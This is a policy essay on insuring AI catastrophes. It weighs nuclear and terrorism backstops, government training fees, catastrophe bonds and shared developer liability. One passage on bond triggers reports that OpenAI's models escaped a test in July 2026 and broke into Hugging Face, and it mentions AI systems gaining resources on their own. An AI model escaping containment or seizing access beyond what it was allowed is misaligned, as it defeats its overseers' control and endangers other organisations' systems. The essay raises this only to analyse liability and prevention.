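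The industry owes nothing beyond that limit. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money, and the Act doesn't say where it would come from, so AIUC's report oversimplifies when it describes the government as paying for the rest. The government does promise to cover some losses at very small reactors, up to a total of $560 million.

The scheme has worked well for accidents of the size that have happened so far. After Three Mile Island, insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families sent back what they hadn't spent. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

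No American accident has yet used up the private insurance, so the shared payments remain untested. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the owners would have to pay for each reactor's release separately. Victims would depend on Congress for the other $42 billion or more.

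The shared payments give an owner little reason to take care of its own plant, but they do give it a stake in how other owners behave. A company with one of the 95 reactors pays about one ninety-fifth of the excess, whether the accident happens at its plant or at another company's. It has other reasons to be careful, such as the risk of losing the plant.

Insurers acted on that shared interest by inspecting plants. As Trout explains, American Nuclear Insurers has no competitor in liability insurance, so it can give owners its inspection reports and safety advice without worrying about losing them to a more lenient insurer. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator also required at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site. Only the industry's mutual sells that cover, and it insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so an operator that left the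 institute could have trouble meeting the federal requirement. The regulator inspects the same plants, which makes it hard to say how much insurers contributed to the industry's safety record, but public rules clearly gave them much of their power.

### Terrorism insurance in the United States and Britain

After September 11, Congress chose a scheme that relied more on taxpayers. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. If the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the damage is large enough, each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government then pays most of the rest (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

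Suppose an attack costs an insurer $1 billion, its deductible is $200 million and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. The insurer pays $360 million and the government pays $640 million. If industry-wide losses stay below a certain level, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on business insurance, which falls on policyholders everywhere, including those who took good precautions.

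Britain had the same problem a decade earlier. Irish Republican Army bombs hit London's financial district in 1992 and 1993, and reinsurers, which insure other insurers, stopped covering terrorism there. The government and the insurance industry set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism risks, and the government agreed to pay for losses too large for Pool Re. In 2018, Pool Re began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism. Insurers buy cover from Pool Re before an attack, whereas the American government charges nothing until afterwards. AIUC's report calls the American program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

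The same subsidy would do more harm in AI, because developers have more control over the risk. A landlord with terrorism insurance can hire guards or strengthen the windows, but can't control whether terrorists attack. An AI developer decides how to train its model, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it. Free cover would weaken the developer's incentive to make those decisions carefully.

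The American program includes a yearly exercise that looks worth copying even if one opposes the subsidy. The Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers with at least $10 million in relevant premiums to estimate how much they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack shuts down a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI and report that the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The exercise would help a government estimate how much an AI disaster might cost, but not how likely one is.

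### Layers of cover for AI

AIUC's plan for AI catastrophes borrows from the nuclear scheme. Private insurers would pay the first losses, the industry would pay the next, perhaps through a mutual, and the government would pay the rest. CSIS puts the private cover at roughly $500 million and the industry pool in the low tens of billions, although AIUC calls the proportions in its diagram illustrative.

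The government could ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or regular payments from developers. It could also give insurers summaries of how models performed in classified tests of whether they help people build weapons. No private tester could produce that information.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on losses before fixing the details. AIUC disagrees because it thinks waiting led the insurance market to freeze in 2001. Both have a point, and the annual exercise that Carpenter and colleagues propose would be an inexpensive way to start. It could help Congress decide how much each layer should pay, but not how much to charge each developer.

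### Charging developers before a disaster

Trout proposes a more ambitious plan for risks too large to insure. The government would promise to pay for AI disasters and, in exchange, charge developers a fee every time they trained a model above a certain size. If experts put the chance that a model would cause a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1 percent, the fee would be $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk would save $500 million.

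Nuclear operators also used to pay the government for protection, but their fee was the plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate, so running the plant more safely did not lower it.

To set a better fee, Trout would survey experts, including people at AI companies, every year or so. Nobody can check their answers in advance, so Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents expected. If 30 percent of respondents say the risk is 0.1 percent, but on average they predicted that only 15 percent would, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Under the method's assumptions, each person does best by answering honestly if enough of the others do.

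Developers would be tempted to give low estimates to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. But even honest experts can badly misjudge the risk of something that has never happened.

The survey would also have to distinguish between developers. Trout's sample question is only about how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of computing power would be. A fee based on that alone would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fee, because a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by adding a safeguard.

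Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add much more money to those with several backers. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This would give developers a reason to fund research that their rivals can also use.

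The catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose would also make developers pay in advance, but investors would bear the loss instead of taxpayers. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money, keeping it available even if the developer went bankrupt. Developers that scored worse on an independent index of safety practices would pay investors a higher rate.

Reti and Weil think this market could grow within years from an initial $500 million to between $3 billion and $5 billion. AIUC is more doubtful about relying on bonds, which supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance. This is partly because investors have to put up all the money at the start, which makes the cover expensive.

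AI bonds have another drawback. A hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall, so investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That would work, but the bets cost money, and investors would presumably want a higher return on the bonds to pay for them.

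Reti and Weil also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might also mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk and preferred to buy something else.

### Making rivals pay afterwards

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that the leading AI developers pay for a catastrophe if the developer responsible can't, with riskier developers paying more. State funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails work similarly.

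If the developer with $10 billion in assets causes its $100 billion loss, its rivals owe the remaining $90 billion. Four rivals with risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would pay $36 billion, $27 billion, $18 billion and $9 billion.

The developer still can't lose more than $10 billion, so it has no more reason than before to buy the $100 million precaution. But halving the 1 percent chance of this disaster would save its rivals an average of $450 million a year. They would gain by paying for the precaution themselves, if they knew about the danger and could get the developer to accept their help. Friedman hopes that developers would respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety research or setting up a mutual.

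Nuclear operators responded to a shared danger in roughly this way, but they rarely compete for the same customers and have few secrets to protect from each other, whereas AI developers guard their methods closely. Friedman's suggested measures of risk, such as computing power and revenue from AI, would also reward developers for being small rather than for being careful.

The possible bills are a bigger problem. A nuclear operator can owe at most about $166 million per reactor for another operator's accident. Under Friedman's plan, a careful AI developer could owe tens of billions of dollars, just after a disaster had frightened away its customers and investors. It might go bankrupt too, leaving more for the others to pay. Lawmakers could limit each developer's share, but then victims would again not be fully compensated.

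The table shows who would pay for the $100 billion loss under each plan. For the layered plan, it uses the amounts in today's nuclear scheme.

| Plan | What triggers payment | Who pays for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's layers | An AI catastrophe, as defined by law | Private insurers pay $0.5 billion, the industry $15.8 billion and the government $83.7 billion |
| Trout's government cover | A disaster of a kind the program covers | The government pays all of it, after collecting fees |
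| Reti and Weil's bonds, at their initial size | A measurable event, a court decision or total industry losses above a set level | Investors pay $0.5 billion and the developer pays $10 billion; victims bear the rest |
| Friedman's shared liability | The responsible developer can't pay the damages | The developer pays $10 billion and its rivals pay $90 billion, if they can |

### How a backstop changes incentives

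Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy because its limit on liability spares the nuclear industry some of the cost of the worst accidents. The same limit could make a rich AI developer less careful. Without the limit, a developer with $200 billion would take the $100 million precaution, because doing so would save it an average of $500 million a year. If the law limited its liability to $16.3 billion, the precaution would save it only about $82 million a year, so the developer would not take it.

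Trout replies that every company's liability is already limited to what it can pay, so a developer will have more at stake if lawmakers set the cap well above that amount and make it insure up to the cap. This is right for the developer with $10 billion. With $16.3 billion of compulsory insurance, the precaution would be worth $82 million to it instead of $50 million, as long as the insurer could check that the precaution was in place. That is still less than the precaution costs. The argument doesn't work for Alphabet, which could pay far more than $16.3 billion.

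Supporters of a backstop also reply that a formal scheme lets the government charge in advance for help it would probably have to give anyway. In the example, the government would bear the last $83.7 billion. If it charged a fair price for covering that loss, the precaution would cut the developer's fee by about $418 million, restoring the full $500 million incentive. But if it charged every developer the same fee, the precaution would not lower the fee, and the critics would be right. The case for a backstop therefore depends heavily on whether someone can tell safer developers from riskier ones.

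If nobody can, the government could impose safety rules in return for its protection. It already does this for the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department covers their entire liability for an accident, so the cost of claims gives them no reason to be careful. But it can fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees who knowingly and willfully do so can face criminal penalties.

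Trout would also have the government's program expire or shrink over time, so that private companies took on more of the risk as they became able to. The nuclear scheme is a discouraging example, because Congress has extended it repeatedly since 1957, most recently until the end of 2065.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe?

A nuclear accident is fairly easy to recognize. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known locations and overseen by one federal agency. CSIS points out that a flaw in an AI model might cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies with no common regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over which events count as AI incidents. If a criminal uses a chatbot to improve an ordinary computer virus, for instance, it isn't obvious how much of the damage is due to AI.

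Disputes over what a policy excludes can delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded. About $1.4 billion was at stake. The two sides settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case.

CSIS wants the law to state beforehand which model failures count, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides. Having one official decide would prevent some lawsuits, but it would also make the decision political, so insurers and developers would have to guess whether a future Treasury secretary would want to certify an AI catastrophe.

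Trout's suggested definition could combine the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat and what was harmed, such as a power grid. It would also include near misses, events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but didn't. This would make developers attend to near misses, but a court would have to decide how bad they could have been.

Bonds could avoid some of these arguments by paying out after a measurable event. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system that gains access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. But an event that is easy to measure may not be the one that hurts people. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they did little harm, but a bond that paid whenever a model broke into another company's computers would have paid out. The same bond would pay nothing if a model helped somebody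 start a pandemic without such a break-in.

Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measurable event freezes the investors' money and a court later decides who gets it. This protects the money but doesn't get it to victims quickly. A bond that pays when industry-wide AI losses reach a set level would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame. But careful developers would then share the cost of other companies' failures, and somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

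None of these problems rules out a backstop. The law could limit it to a few narrowly defined events, such as a failure of one widely used model that costs its users more than $10 billion in a month. But a narrow definition will miss some disasters. Nuclear schemes also set time limits on claims, so a similar AI scheme would fit sudden failures better than harm that builds up slowly.

### When only prevention is left

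Even governments can't cover every loss. A government could probably borrow enough to rebuild after a $100 billion attack on the power grid. After a pandemic that killed millions, it could support the victims' families, but no payment would undo the deaths. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such a risk.

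A fee can make a developer more careful even if nobody survives to collect compensation, because the developer pays it before training the model. Reti and Weil make a related argument for their bonds. They say the safety practices that lower a developer's rate might also make much worse disasters less likely.

The fee stops being useful as a price when the risk is extinction, though. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that would justify a fee of $80 billion for a single training run. A one-in-a-thousand chance would justify $80 trillion, which no company could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban. The experts' choice between two tiny probabilities would therefore determine whether the developer could go ahead. Some experts don't think the overall danger is tiny. Friedman cites a 2023 survey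 in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 percent.

Financial schemes work best for losses that money can largely repair and that leave somebody able to pay. The $10 billion failure of a shared model is such a loss, and a much larger cyberattack probably is too, if the government has agreed in advance to help. If a disaster kills a great many people, these schemes can pay for only part of the harm. The only option for harm that nobody could survive or reverse is to prevent it by containing models during tests, protecting them from theft, and refusing to train or release those whose dangers nobody knows how to control.
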